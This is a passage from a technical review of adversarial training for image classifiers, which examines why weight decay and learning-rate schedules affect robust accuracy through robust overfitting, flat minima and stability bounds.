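Friendly adversarial training, a 2020 method, stops the training attack early so that the altered images are less extreme. Pang and colleagues added this to PGD-AT on WRN-34-10, with λ at 0.0005 and the rest of the setup unchanged. Clean accuracy rose by 2.2 to 2.7 points, but AutoAttack accuracy fell by 2.0 to 2.8. Under PGD-10, a weaker attack, accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 1.1 points, which makes the loss of robustness look small. The model released with the method scores 53.51% under AutoAttack at λ = 0.0002, above the PGD-AT baseline, so adding this one component to PGD-AT may not reproduce everything that made the original method effective.

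More recent papers often use the same settings for all methods. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses the same λ, learning rate and batch size for its method, PGD-AT, TRADES and several others. It keeps the older methods' other hyperparameters at their original values, but tunes the new method's penalty on held-out images. That could favour the new method slightly, because the original values may suit a different λ.

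Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, propose RPAT, which adds a penalty that makes a network's raw scores change in proportion as an image moves from its clean version to its attacked one. They had found that after PGD-AT, the scores changed less on images where the attack succeeded than on images where it failed. They concluded that training had already made the network too insensitive on the images where the attack succeeded. They trained with λ at 0.0005 and a piecewise schedule for 110 epochs, or 200 when comparing with other recent methods. They report higher clean and robust accuracy than four common baselines on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. If the baselines used the same settings, neither λ nor the schedule can explain that improvement.

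Another approach is to tune the settings separately for each method, as *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) does for PGD-AT and TRADES, using 40 pretrained networks on six datasets. When it retrains a whole network, the pretrained layers and the new output layer can have different learning rates and values of λ. TRADES performs better overall, by a larger margin on large networks. This suggests that it keeps its advantage after tuning, although the study covers pretrained networks and small datasets, and its results include kinds of image damage that no attacker chose.

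*The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025), which studies how to choose a smaller set of training images, still trains TRADES at the old λ of 0.0002, with learning-rate drops at epochs 75 and 90. It uses 0.0005 for two of its three ordinary training experiments. Its TRADES models all share the same λ, so comparisons among them are unaffected. But if the results from Pang and colleagues carry over, those models could be two to four points less robust than they would be at 0.0005, a larger difference than TRADES's gain over PGD-AT.

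## Is robust accuracy more sensitive because adversarial training overfits?

Overfitting explains much of the learning-rate schedule's effect on robust accuracy, but less of weight decay's. Researchers have tested four main explanations of robust overfitting: too little training data, memorised examples, an imbalance between the network and the attack, and sharp minima of the loss. Most of this work tries to explain why robust accuracy falls after the best checkpoint. The weight-decay comparisons mostly use the best checkpoint itself, so explaining the fall doesn't necessarily explain their results.

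### Which test images change

In ordinary training, λ has little effect on clean accuracy. Pang and colleagues trained WRN-34-10 on unaltered CIFAR-10 images with λ at 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0005, and all three networks ended with similar clean accuracy. They conclude that robustness is a harder target than clean accuracy and more sensitive to training settings. However, λ also barely changed the clean accuracy of their adversarially trained networks. Comparing the clean accuracy of ordinarily trained networks with the robust accuracy of adversarially trained ones changes both the training and the measure.

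The next table uses clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD-10 to split the CIFAR-10 test images into three groups. I assume that an image the network gets wrong without an attack also counts as wrong under attack. The first two rows show the WRN-34-10 networks from Pang and colleagues, and the last two show checkpoints from one run of a wide residual network by Rice and colleagues.

| Network | Wrong without an attack (%) | Wrong only under attack (%) | Correct under attack (%) |
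|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.0005 | 13.9 | 29.5 | 56.6 |
| λ = 0.0001 | 14.1 | 36.4 | 49.5 |
| Best checkpoint | 13.9 | 29.3 | 56.8 |
| Final checkpoint | 13.4 | 38.0 | 48.6 |

Lowering λ and training for too long have almost the same effect. Both leave the share of test images misclassified without an attack nearly unchanged, but add seven to nine points to the share misclassified only under attack. The decision boundary now lies close enough to these additional images for the attack to reach it. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) follows individual test images between the best and last checkpoints and also finds that the images that lose robustness are still classified correctly without an attack.

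Part of the difference in sensitivity comes from the measure. Clean accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary an image lies. Robust accuracy also depends on whether the boundary is more than ε away, so a small shift of the boundary can change robust accuracy without changing clean accuracy. The same shift could go unnoticed in ordinary training, because an ordinary network has almost no robust accuracy at 8/255, whatever its λ. A fairer test would attack ordinary networks with a much smaller ε, at which they still classify some images correctly, and compare robust accuracy across values of λ.

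Random variation between runs doesn't explain why robust accuracy is more sensitive than clean accuracy. When Gowal and colleagues trained the same baseline ten times, clean accuracy varied about five times as much as robust accuracy.

The measure can't be the whole explanation, because clean accuracy sometimes falls too. On ImageNet it fell by 13.5 points between the best and final checkpoints, although those figures are noisy. Rice and colleagues also trained on CIFAR-100 against an attacker limited by the Euclidean length of the whole change rather than by the change to each pixel value. After the best checkpoint, robust error rose from 56.8% to 62.5% and clean error from 37.5% to 39.9%.

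The measure also doesn't explain why the boundary moves closer to test images while the network becomes more robust on its training images, and researchers have not agreed on an answer. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists work based on data requirements, the expressive power of networks and the stability of training, among other approaches. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* notes that researchers still treat overfitting in ordinary, multi-step and single-step adversarial training as separate problems.

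### Too few training images

Robust classification may need more data than standard classification, as Schmidt and colleagues argued in 2018. *Does Order Matter* notes that the extra amount can be large even in very simple models of the data. If 50,000 images are plenty for clean accuracy but too few for robust accuracy, anything that limits overfitting should matter more for robust accuracy.

A small calculation shows how the two needs can differ. Suppose each input has 10,000 entries. In one class every entry is 1 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5, and in the other it is −1 plus the same kind of noise. The learner flips the sign of the training examples from the second class, averages all n examples, and uses the average w as its weights. It labels a new input x by the sign of

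Σ wᵢxᵢ

With a single training example, this sum averages about 10,000 for an input from the first class, with a standard deviation of about 2,550. The noise largely cancels across the 10,000 entries, so the label is correct more than 99.9% of the time.

Now let an attacker change each entry by up to ε = 0.5. The best attack moves every entry against the sign of its weight, which lowers the sum by

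ε Σ |wᵢ|

The weights from one example are mostly noise and have an average size of about 4.1. The attack therefore lowers the sum by about 20,300, twice the sum's average value, and robust accuracy is close to zero. With 25 examples, the average size falls to about 1.2, the attack lowers the sum by only 5,800, and the learner is almost always right with or without an attack. Noise in the weights hurts more under attack because the attacker can exploit all of it at once.

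In this example, weight decay would not make up for the missing data, because shrinking all the weights by the same factor never changes the sign of the sum. A shortage of data can therefore make robust accuracy fragile without making it depend on λ.

Experiments with extra images partly support this explanation. Rice and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on batches that were half CIFAR-10 and half extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier. Severe robust overfitting disappeared, and the best robust error fell from 46.7% to 40.2%. But robust error still varied by almost ten percentage points late in training, and its average over the last epochs, 47.1%, was no better than with early stopping and no extra images.

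The comparisons by Gowal and colleagues allow a more direct check because they cover both settings with and without 500,000 extra images. If a shortage of data makes the settings matter, extra images should shrink their effects. The effect of the schedule did shrink. Using cosine instead of piecewise lowered robust accuracy by 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 alone and by 0.5 with the extra images. But the effect of reducing λ from 0.0005 to 0.0001 grew, from a loss of 0.1 points to a loss of 1.0. This increase is small and may be partly chance, but it doesn't support the idea that weight decay makes up for missing data.

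The number of images doesn't predict overfitting across datasets either. ImageNet has far more images than CIFAR-10, yet robust accuracy on ImageNet fell by 22.8 points after the best checkpoint. ImageNet also has many more classes and larger images, so training on it may require much more data.

The evidence poorly fits a simple version of the explanation, that the network is too large for its data. Rice and colleagues trained wide residual networks of depth 28 with different widths. Doubling the width factor from 10 to 20 lowered the best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final robust error from 51.4% to 48.8%. Longer training raised robust error at every width, but beyond a width factor of about 5, extra width lowered even the final error.

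Some later work still treats limited data as the underlying cause. Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation, which trains against the worst shift of the whole data distribution within a set distance, also shows robust overfitting. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) attributes this to the method's failure to account for statistical error, the difference between the training sample and the population it comes from. Adding protection against this error reduced the overfitting.

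### Memorising hard examples

An attack can make an image near the boundary between two classes look ambiguous, but adversarial training still trains the network to give the original class a probability of 100%. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) argues that this makes some labels effectively wrong during training, even though they are right for the unaltered images. In this account, the network first learns the easier images. After the learning rate drops, it memorises the hard ones, which distorts the boundary and lowers robust accuracy on test images.

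They first checked whether a network can memorise attacked images by training WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with random labels, which left nothing to learn except the individual images. TRADES still reached almost 100% accuracy on the attacked training images, so the network has enough capacity to memorise them. PGD-AT failed to converge, which they attribute to unstable gradients.

Two further observations fit the hypothesis. First, robust overfitting did not occur with a small attack limit, under which labels should remain appropriate, and *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* found only a mild decline at 2/255. Second, which images are hard appears to depend on the dataset rather than the training run. Dong and colleagues trained two networks from different random starts and ranked the training images by their loss under attack. The rank correlation (Kendall's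 τ) was 0.85, which means that about 92% of image pairs were in the same order in both rankings.

To discourage memorisation, they used temporal ensembling. This method keeps a running average p of the network's past predictions for each training image and updates it once per epoch:

p ← 0.9p + 0.1f(x)

The loss then includes a penalty on the squared distance between p and the prediction for the attacked image. If the network has been unsure about an image for many epochs, the penalty discourages it from suddenly becoming confident. On a ResNet-18, with λ and the schedule unchanged, accuracy under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint rose from 47.74% to 50.59%, and the fall from the best to the final checkpoint shrank from 5.9 points to 1.0. With label smoothing, which softens every label equally, the fall was 4.6 points. This suggests that it matters which labels the training softens.

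Another result in the same paper makes memorisation a poor explanation for the effect of weight decay. Dong and colleagues trained TRADES with several combinations of data augmentation, weight decay and dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training). None of these significantly changed the network's ability to memorise attacked images, whether the labels were true or random. Ghiasi and colleagues' network, trained at their best fixed λ, also fitted its attacked training images almost perfectly. Weight decay could still affect how soon memorisation starts. Pang and colleagues saw earlier overfitting at small λ, and a run that ends ten epochs after the learning-rate drop leaves little time for overfitting.

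*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) reports that deliberately adding label noise reduced overfitting, as measured by the loss on attacked test images. This also complicates the hypothesis that noisy labels cause robust overfitting, because more noise should then make it worse. The result may still be compatible with the hypothesis if the added noise changes from epoch to epoch, because the network then can't memorise it and the noise works like label smoothing.

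### An imbalance between the network and the attack

*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) objects that memorised labels do not explain why ordinary training hardly overfits. Dong and colleagues partly answer this, because in their account the labels become inappropriate only under attack. Wang and colleagues instead start from the min-max objective, in which the network lowers the loss and the attack raises it. At a high learning rate, they argue, the two stay balanced and robust accuracy stays level. When the rate drops, the network can fit finer details, so it lowers the loss on the training images more than the attack can raise it.

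They explain why this harms test accuracy in terms of non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the class but that a small change to the image can reverse. Suppose an attack adds faint patterns typical of dogs to a training picture of a cat, so that the network classifies it as a dog. At a low learning rate, the network can memorise the altered picture, and it learns to treat those patterns as signs of a cat. Test pictures of dogs already contain similar patterns, so an attacker can make the network classify a dog as a cat by strengthening them, which is easier than adding patterns from another class.

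Wang and colleagues tested the first step by collecting attacked training images that a network got wrong at epoch 60. If the learning rate never dropped, the network classified fewer than 25% of them correctly at epoch 150 or later, but after a drop it got most of them right.

The second step implies that if the network often mistook attacked cats for dogs in training before the learning-rate drop, it should misclassify attacked dogs in the test set as cats more often after it. Across pairs of classes, the correlation between these two errors rose steadily after the drop and stayed close to zero without one. This supports the proposed link between training and test errors, but it doesn't rule out memorisation, since learning the right label for a badly altered cat is itself a form of memorising a hard example.

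With the attack fixed, they then divided the learning rate at epoch 100 by factors from 1 (no drop) to 20, and larger drops led to more overfitting. With the schedule fixed, they raised the attack limit from zero to 20/255, and overfitting increased up to a limit of about 10/255 and then decreased. If ambiguous labels were the only cause, overfitting should have kept increasing, because stronger attacks make more images ambiguous. Wang and colleagues argue that it decreased because the network can no longer fit such strong attacks, even at a low learning rate.

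The emphasis on a sudden drop in the learning rate is harder to defend, because Rice and colleagues also saw robust accuracy fall when the learning rate was constant and low. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that milder schedules delay robust overfitting but don't prevent it. The explanation works better if the network's advantage comes from the low rate itself rather than the drop.

With that change, the explanation might extend to weight decay. In layers with batch normalisation, a small λ lets the weights grow, which lowers the effective learning rate even if the schedule keeps η constant. Networks with a small λ should then begin to overfit before any scheduled drop, as Pang and colleagues observed. Low λ and late training would therefore lead to the same state, which fits the similar rows in the table of test images. The explanation is still a conjecture for adversarial training, and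 it must account for the robustness gap that remained when Pang and colleagues dropped the rate before overfitting began.

Wang and colleagues also found that, with weight averaging, halving the learning rate gave higher peak robust accuracy than dividing it by ten, with only a slight decline afterwards. Rice and colleagues, who did not average the weights, got their best result by dividing the rate by about 17. A plausible reason is that averaging already smooths out the fluctuations that a low rate would otherwise reduce, so a large drop mainly adds overfitting.

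### Sharp minima

A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. The weights that are best for the training images are usually not quite the best for the test images, and this mismatch raises the test loss less near a flat minimum than near a sharp one. A small λ or a long time at a low learning rate could therefore lower robust accuracy if it leads to sharper minima.

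Stutz and colleagues measured flatness by adding random changes ν to the weights and attacking the images again:

E over ν [ max over δ of L(w + ν, x + δ, y) ] − max over δ of L(w, x + δ, y)

They average the result over test images. A low value means a flat minimum. In each layer, the length of ν is at most a fixed fraction, up to one half, of the length of the layer's weights. They also define a worst-case version, which searches for the most harmful ν within a much smaller range.

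"Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima" found that the minimum of a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 became sharper as the model overfitted. It measured sharpness by how much the loss on attacked images rose under random and worst-case changes to the weights. During training, both measures were clearly correlated with the loss on attacked test images. The relationship was similar across many finished models, and stronger for random changes than for worst-case ones. TRADES, MART, training with extra images, and ordinary regularisers such as weight decay all produced flatter minima and better robustness than PGD-AT.

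Dong and colleagues provide some independent support. Using networks trained on true and random labels, they compared four possible predictors of the gap between robust accuracy on training and test data. Two measured the size of the weights, one measured the curvature of the loss as the image changes, and one measured the flatness of the loss as the weights change. Flatness was more reliable than the other three, which sometimes made networks trained on random labels look simpler than those trained on true labels.

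The correlation holds after controlling for the scale of the weights. In Stutz and colleagues' baseline network, the largest curvature of the loss was 1,990. Scaling the network up reduced it to 505 and scaling it down raised it to 7,936, with no effect on robustness. Their own measures avoid this dependence on scale because ν scales with the weights, so the link between weight decay and flatness is not just a result of smaller weights.

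Other explanations for the correlation are harder to rule out. Within one run, flatness and robustness both change after the learning rate drops, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. The main comparison also uses the loss on attacked images, which can change without a similar change in robust accuracy. On test images this loss rose to about 4, whereas assigning equal probability to all ten classes would give 2.3. Most of the excess came from very confident wrong answers. Larger raw scores increase the loss on wrong answers and can also make the loss more sensitive to changes in the weights, so part of the correlation may reflect confidence.

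In Stutz and colleagues' experiments, training with Adam or with smaller batches improved robustness without making plots of the loss around the resulting weights look flatter. Stutz and colleagues warn that such plots are an unreliable way to judge flatness. They also found no correlation between robustness and the largest curvature. This weakens the argument that a low learning rate harms robustness by raising the stability limit of 2/η, because that limit applies to the largest curvature. However, differences in weight scale between models could explain the lack of correlation.

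Making the minimum flatter on purpose is a better test of cause and effect. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), from Wu and colleagues, does this by training the network at weights that an attack has changed to raise the loss. It improves robustness and greatly reduces overfitting. In Stutz and colleagues' plots, however, an AWP network looks flat in random directions but very sharp in the worst-case directions that AWP targets, so the method may not work in the way its design suggests.

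### One test of several remedies

If only one of the explanations were right, its remedy should work much better than the others. Wang and colleagues compared several remedies on CIFAR-10, training for 200 epochs and using held-out images to choose the best checkpoint. Their own method, ReBAT, averages the weights, keeps the network's predictions close to those of the averaged network, and uses a smaller drop in the learning rate. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

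| Method | ResNet-18, best (%) | ResNet-18, final (%) | WRN-34-10, best (%) | WRN-34-10, final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 47.51 | 42.31 | 51.94 | 45.87 |
| Weight averaging | 49.89 | 43.83 | 52.65 | 46.34 |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.12 | 49.09 | 52.88 | 50.56 |
| Averaging and softer labels (Chen and colleagues) | 49.82 | 49.37 | 53.59 | 53.55 |
| AWP | 50.09 | 49.85 | 53.32 | 53.38 |
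| ReBAT | 51.13 | 51.22 | 54.78 | 54.80 |

Every remedy except weight averaging alone removes most of the decline. ReBAT scores highest, but Wang and colleagues designed it and ran the comparison. At the best checkpoint, it leads the next method in the table by only 1.0 to 1.2 points. The results therefore do little to distinguish between the explanations. Softer labels, flatter minima and a smaller learning-rate drop may all limit how closely the network fits individual attacked images.

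The remedies for overfitting also raise robust accuracy at the best checkpoint, by 0.7 to 3.6 points, so overfitting may already be lowering it before any decline is visible. Weight decay (λ) could then affect the best checkpoint by changing overfitting, even though early stopping removes the later decline. Repeating Pang and colleagues' λ comparison with AWP or temporal ensembling would test this. If overfitting causes the sensitivity to λ, the 5.8-point difference between λ = 0.0001 and λ = 0.0005 should shrink.

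## Does the adversarial objective itself make these settings matter more?

There is good theoretical reason to expect adversarial training to be more sensitive to the learning rate than standard training. The worst altered image depends on the weights, so the gradient can jump when the weights barely move. There is less reason to expect greater sensitivity to weight decay, because shrinking a network's weights doesn't by itself make its decisions more robust. For both settings, the known mathematical bounds are too loose to explain differences of a few percentage points.

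### The worst attack on a linear classifier

As in the earlier example with 10,000 entries per input, a linear classifier labels an input x by the sign of w·x, the sum of the products wᵢxᵢ. For classes y = 1 and y = −1, the margin y(w·x) is positive when the label is right. The worst attack lowers each term y wᵢxᵢ by ε|wᵢ|, which leaves a margin of

y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The table applies this to x = (0.5, 0.05) with y = 1 and ε = 0.1.

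| w | Margin without attack | ε‖w‖₁ | Margin under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| (0, 1) | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| (2, 0) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| (0, 2) | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

All four classifiers label x correctly without an attack, but only (1, 0) and (2, 0) still do under attack. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same length and so the same L2 penalty. They differ in robustness because (1, 0) relies on a coordinate much larger than ε and (0, 1) relies on one smaller than ε.

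### Do small weights help?

The table shows that shrinking all the weights of a linear classifier by the same factor does not make it harder to attack. Doubling or halving w scales the margin and the damage the attacker can do equally, so no decision changes, attacked or not. A correct label can survive an attack limit of up to y(w·x)/‖w‖₁, which does not depend on the scale of w. For linear classifiers, this contradicts the common claim that weight decay makes a model harder to attack because small weights make a smooth function, whose output changes little when the input does.

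Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, raise the same objection. All positive multiples of w define the same boundary, so there is no prior reason to expect small weights to generalise better. The objection also applies to the output layer of a deep network, where halving the weights and biases halves every score without changing the ranking of the classes. If weight decay raises robust accuracy, it must do so by leading training to a different solution.

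In the two-coordinate example, weight decay can turn a negative margin under attack into a positive one. Suppose ordinary training starts from w = (0, 1) with x as the only training input, so every gradient step adds a multiple of x to w. Without decay, once the steps have added 0.2x in total, w is (0.1, 1.01), and the margin is about 0.10 without an attack and −0.01 under attack. Decay shrinks the whole vector, but the gradient steps keep adding to the part that came from x. If the starting part has halved while the part from x is still 0.2x, w is (0.1, 0.51). The margin without an attack falls to about 0.08, but the margin under attack rises to about 0.01.

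Weight decay also changes how much each training image influences the model. Galloway and colleagues describe weight decay as scaling the loss and adversarial training as shifting the data relative to it. For a correctly classified image at distance d from the boundary, the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−‖w‖d)), and the image's influence on the next update is proportional to 1/(1 + e^(‖w‖d)). When ‖w‖ is 1, an image at distance 0.1 has 1.8 times the influence of one at distance 1. When ‖w‖ is 10, it has almost 6,000 times the influence. By keeping the weights small, decay lets nearly all the images affect the boundary's position, rather than only the few closest to it.

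Galloway and colleagues tested weight decay on a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25. An earlier model by Goodfellow and colleagues had an error of 1.6% without an attack and 99% under the worst attack. Training from a random start with a strong L2 penalty lowered the attacked error to 64%. A penalty on ‖w‖₁, the quantity in the attack formula, lowered it to 43%. Both models had an error of about 4% without an attack. Using the average 3 minus the average 7 as the weights gave an attacked error of about 60%. A change of scale can't produce any of these gains, so they must come from the direction of w.

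None of those classifiers were trained adversarially, and adversarial training can find a robust direction without decay. For example, at w = (0.1, 1.01), the worst attack changes x to (0.4, −0.05), and a gradient step on this input raises the useful weight and lowers the vulnerable one. The linear case therefore shows how decay could improve robust accuracy, but not why decay would matter more when training already includes the attack.

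### What the decision-boundary plots can show

Pang and colleagues conclude from their plots that a suitable weight decay λ moves the decision boundary further from the images. By the scaling argument, smaller weights alone can't move the boundary, so the plots suggest that networks trained with different λ differ in more than scale.

Each plot covers only two of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. If the boundary lies outside the attack limit along the PGD-10 axis, we know only that this direction is safe. For w = (0, 1) in the earlier example, a plot along the first coordinate would never reach the boundary, even though the boundary is only 0.05 away along the second.

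The random axis is even less informative, because a boundary can look distant in a random direction even when an attacker can easily reach it. For a linear classifier with 3,072 weights of equal size, randomly raising or lowering each colour value by ε typically changes the score by about √3,072 ≈ 55 times ε|wᵢ|, while the worst attack changes it by 3,072 times ε|wᵢ|.

A few such slices can illustrate a difference in robustness but can't establish its average size. It would be better to attack every test image, record the size of the smallest perturbation that succeeds, and compare the distribution of these sizes across values of λ. These sizes would be upper bounds on the true distances, because a better attack might succeed with a smaller perturbation.

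### Weight decay and the number of linear regions

Another way to measure how smooth a network's function is would be to count its linear regions. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function within each one. If weight decay left fewer regions near the images, the output might vary less there.

Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, define local complexity as the density of borders between linear regions around the data, averaged over small random changes to the biases. They prove that local complexity gives an upper bound on the total variation of the network's output over the data. Local complexity is itself bounded by the network's representation cost, usually defined as the smallest squared weight norm that can produce the same function. This suggests that weight decay, which favours a small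 weight norm, could improve robustness.

The scale objection applies here too. Halving the output layer's weights and biases halves the total variation of the output without changing any decisions. Halving all the weights and biases in a network with one hidden layer doesn't move any regions, but halves one of Patel and Montúfar's upper bounds on local complexity, because the random changes to the biases stay the same size. A lower value could therefore reflect only smaller weights, with no change in the regions.

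Patel and Montúfar also discuss experiments by Humayun and colleagues, in which the number of regions near the training data fell late in training while robustness improved. Robustness usually falls late in adversarial training, so the result may not apply there. A direct test would be to count the regions near test images in adversarially trained networks that differ only in λ.

### Why the adversarial loss is less smooth

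In the linear example, the worst input depends on the signs of the weights. If w is (1, 0.001), the attack turns x into (0.4, −0.05). If w is (1, −0.001), it turns x into (0.4, 0.15). Changing the second weight by only 0.002 moves the second coordinate of the attacked input by 0.2, which is 2ε.

As a result, the gradient jumps when the second weight crosses zero. With the logistic loss, the gradient with respect to that weight is about 0.02 just above zero and about −0.06 just below. Without an attack, it is about −0.02 on both sides. Gradient descent on the attacked loss therefore keeps pushing the weight back across zero, with steps of about 0.02η down from above and 0.06η up from below, where η is the learning rate. The weight never settles if η is fixed, but a smaller η keeps it closer to zero.

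Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, prove a general version of this. They assume that the ordinary loss is smooth, with C limiting how fast its gradient changes as the weights change and Lₓ limiting how fast it changes as the image changes. For the adversarial loss h they obtain

‖∇h(w₁) − ∇h(w₂)‖ ≤ C‖w₁ − w₂‖ + 2Lₓε

As w₁ approaches w₂, the first term goes to zero but the second stays, so the bound still allows the gradient to jump by an amount that grows with ε. ReLU networks violate the smoothness assumption even without an attack, but Liu and colleagues argue that the attack still makes their gradients change more abruptly.

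One experiment tested for sudden changes in the attacks PGD finds when the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 are moved a short way in opposite directions. Along a random direction, the attacks at the two points were nearly the same. Along the direction where the loss curves most, they differed much more, and robust error rose sharply. Networks trained with a larger ε also had a more sharply curved loss at the end of training, and their gradients stayed larger over the last 2,000 updates.

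These results make it plausible that adversarial training needs a more carefully chosen learning rate. Liu and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, using the Adam optimiser and an attack limit of 0.4 on pixel values from 0 to 1. Raising the limit gradually from zero gave good results over a wider range of learning rates than using the full limit from the start. Warming up the learning rate did not have the same benefit.

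Liu and colleagues lowered the robust error of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 57.3% to 55.7% by gradually raising the perturbation limit during training. They measured the error under 100 steps of Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, and the standard deviation between runs was below 0.2 points. Pang and colleagues found almost no benefit from a similar warm-up, possibly because they scored the best checkpoint, whereas Liu and colleagues scored the model after 200 epochs. If so, the gain might come from less overfitting late in training rather than easier optimisation at the start.

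### A stability bound

A sensitive training process might also generalise badly. Stability theory studies this by comparing two training runs that are identical except for one training image. If the two runs always end with similar weights, no single image can matter much, and the loss on new images should be close to the loss on the training images.

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, apply this to the jumps in the adversarial gradient. Their simplest result assumes that the loss is convex in the weights, that moving the weights a distance r changes the loss by at most L·r, and that the learning rate never exceeds 1/C. To prove it, they track the distance between the two runs' weights.

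1. With n training images, both runs draw the same image with probability 1 − 1/n. For a smooth convex loss, the update could not push them further apart. Because the adversarial gradient can jump, it can add up to 2Lₓεηₜ to their distance, where ηₜ is the learning rate at step t.
2. With probability 1/n, they draw the image that differs. Each gradient has length at most L, so the update adds up to 2Lηₜ, or 2Lηₜ/n on average.
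3. Adding these contributions over all T steps limits the final distance, and multiplying by L turns it into a difference in loss.

The expected gap between the loss on new attacked images and the loss on attacked training images is then at most

L(2Lₓε + 2L/n) · Σηₜ

Adding training images shrinks the 2L/n term but not the 2Lₓε term. At a fixed learning rate η, the part of the bound that more data can't reduce is 2LLₓεηT, which grows with the attack limit ε, the learning rate and the number of steps T. When ε is zero, the formula reduces to the known bound for ordinary training.

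*On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2021) gives an earlier bound. As Xiao and colleagues describe it, that bound treats the adversarial loss as non-smooth in general, and its extra term is proportional to Lη√T whatever the value of ε. It therefore doesn't approach the ordinary bound as ε approaches zero, but it grows more slowly during training than the newer bound. Over the 78,200 steps of a 200-epoch run, and ignoring constant factors, the newer bound is tighter only if 2Lₓε is less than about L/280.

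Later work takes the same approach. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) derives bounds that depend on the data distribution and still grow with ε. *PRBench* (2025), a robustness benchmark, reuses the argument about approximate smoothness. Its one-step formula omits the learning rate from the extra term, which is valid for rates up to 1 but makes the bound much less informative about schedules.

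### What the bound implies for schedules

A schedule affects this bound only through the sum of its learning rates. Over 200 epochs, the sum (epochs times rate) is 10.6 for the piecewise schedule, 10 for cosine, 13.3 for linear and 20 for cyclic. Xiao and colleagues note that a cyclic schedule has the same bound as a fixed rate with the same average. They attribute the benefit of cyclic schedules to usually needing fewer steps, which works like early stopping. This explanation agrees with the good results from short cyclic runs.

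They also combine the bound with a limit on how far training is from finishing. At a fixed rate, the combined bound is lowest after

T* = D / (η√(2LLₓε + 2L²/n))

steps, where D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. Even with unlimited data, T* stays finite, so the formula favours early stopping. If the ε term dominates, an attack limit four times as large halves the best number of steps.

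Xiao and colleagues trained networks at a fixed learning rate of 0.01 with attack limits from 2/255 to 10/255. Robust test accuracy fell faster at larger limits, as expected. However, Wang and colleagues found that overfitting decreased again at limits above about 10/255, whereas the bound keeps growing.

The bound is worse at predicting the effect of the learning rate. Under the bound, training can continue ten times as long at 0.01 as at 0.1, yet Rice and colleagues saw robust accuracy on SVHN start falling sooner when they began at 0.01. Wang and colleagues found more overfitting after larger drops in the rate, even though these make the sum smaller.

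The timing doesn't match either. In the piecewise schedule, 95% of the sum accumulates before the first drop, at epoch 100, so the bound can grow by only about 5% afterwards, when Rice and colleagues saw robust accuracy fall by about eight points. The sum also doesn't explain why Gowal and colleagues got 3.3 points less robust accuracy from a cosine schedule than from a piecewise one, since the two schedules have almost equal sums.

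These mismatches don't disprove the bound, because an upper bound can hold without being close to the true value. An illustrative calculation suggests how loose it may be. With L and Lₓ both set to 1, ε = 8/255 and 391 updates per epoch, the piecewise schedule gives

2 × (8/255) × 391 × 10.55 ≈ 259

A network that assigns equal probability to ten classes has a loss of only 2.3. The bound is informative at this scale only if the product LLₓ is below about 0.01, and the product's value for a real network is unknown.

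Real networks also violate the assumptions. Their loss isn't convex, and a learning rate of 0.1 requires the curvature to stay below 10. Stutz and colleagues measured almost 200 times that in an adversarially trained network. Xiao and colleagues prove a version of their result that doesn't assume convexity, but it requires the learning rate to fall in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of training steps. Starting from 0.1, the rate would have to be below 0.0003 by the end of the first epoch, far lower than in any of the usual schedules at that point.

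### Weight decay in the stability theory

For a convex loss, weight decay limits how far the two runs can drift apart. Each update first multiplies the distance between them by 1 − ηλ and then adds at most η(2Lₓε + 2L/n) on average. The shrinkage and the growth balance at a distance of (2Lₓε + 2L/n)/λ, so the gap in loss is at most

(L/λ)(2Lₓε + 2L/n)

however long training lasts. This follows from a result that Xiao and colleagues prove for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.0005 would cut the bound to a fifth. But at λ = 0.0005, with L and Lₓ again set to 1, the bound is still about 125.

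In *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain why this guarantee doesn't extend to losses that curve downwards in some directions, as those of deep networks do. The penalty would have to outweigh this curvature, but a λ large enough to do that would change the solution too much. They also report that weight decay does not prevent robust overfitting in practice.

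Their alternative pulls the weights towards a slowly moving average u instead of towards zero. It adds (p/2)‖w − u‖² to the loss, where p sets the strength of the pull, and regularly moves u towards w. The method becomes weight decay if u is fixed at zero, and ordinary weight averaging as p approaches zero. They prove that it removes the extra ε term if p is larger than the downward curvature and training solves each intermediate problem accurately enough.

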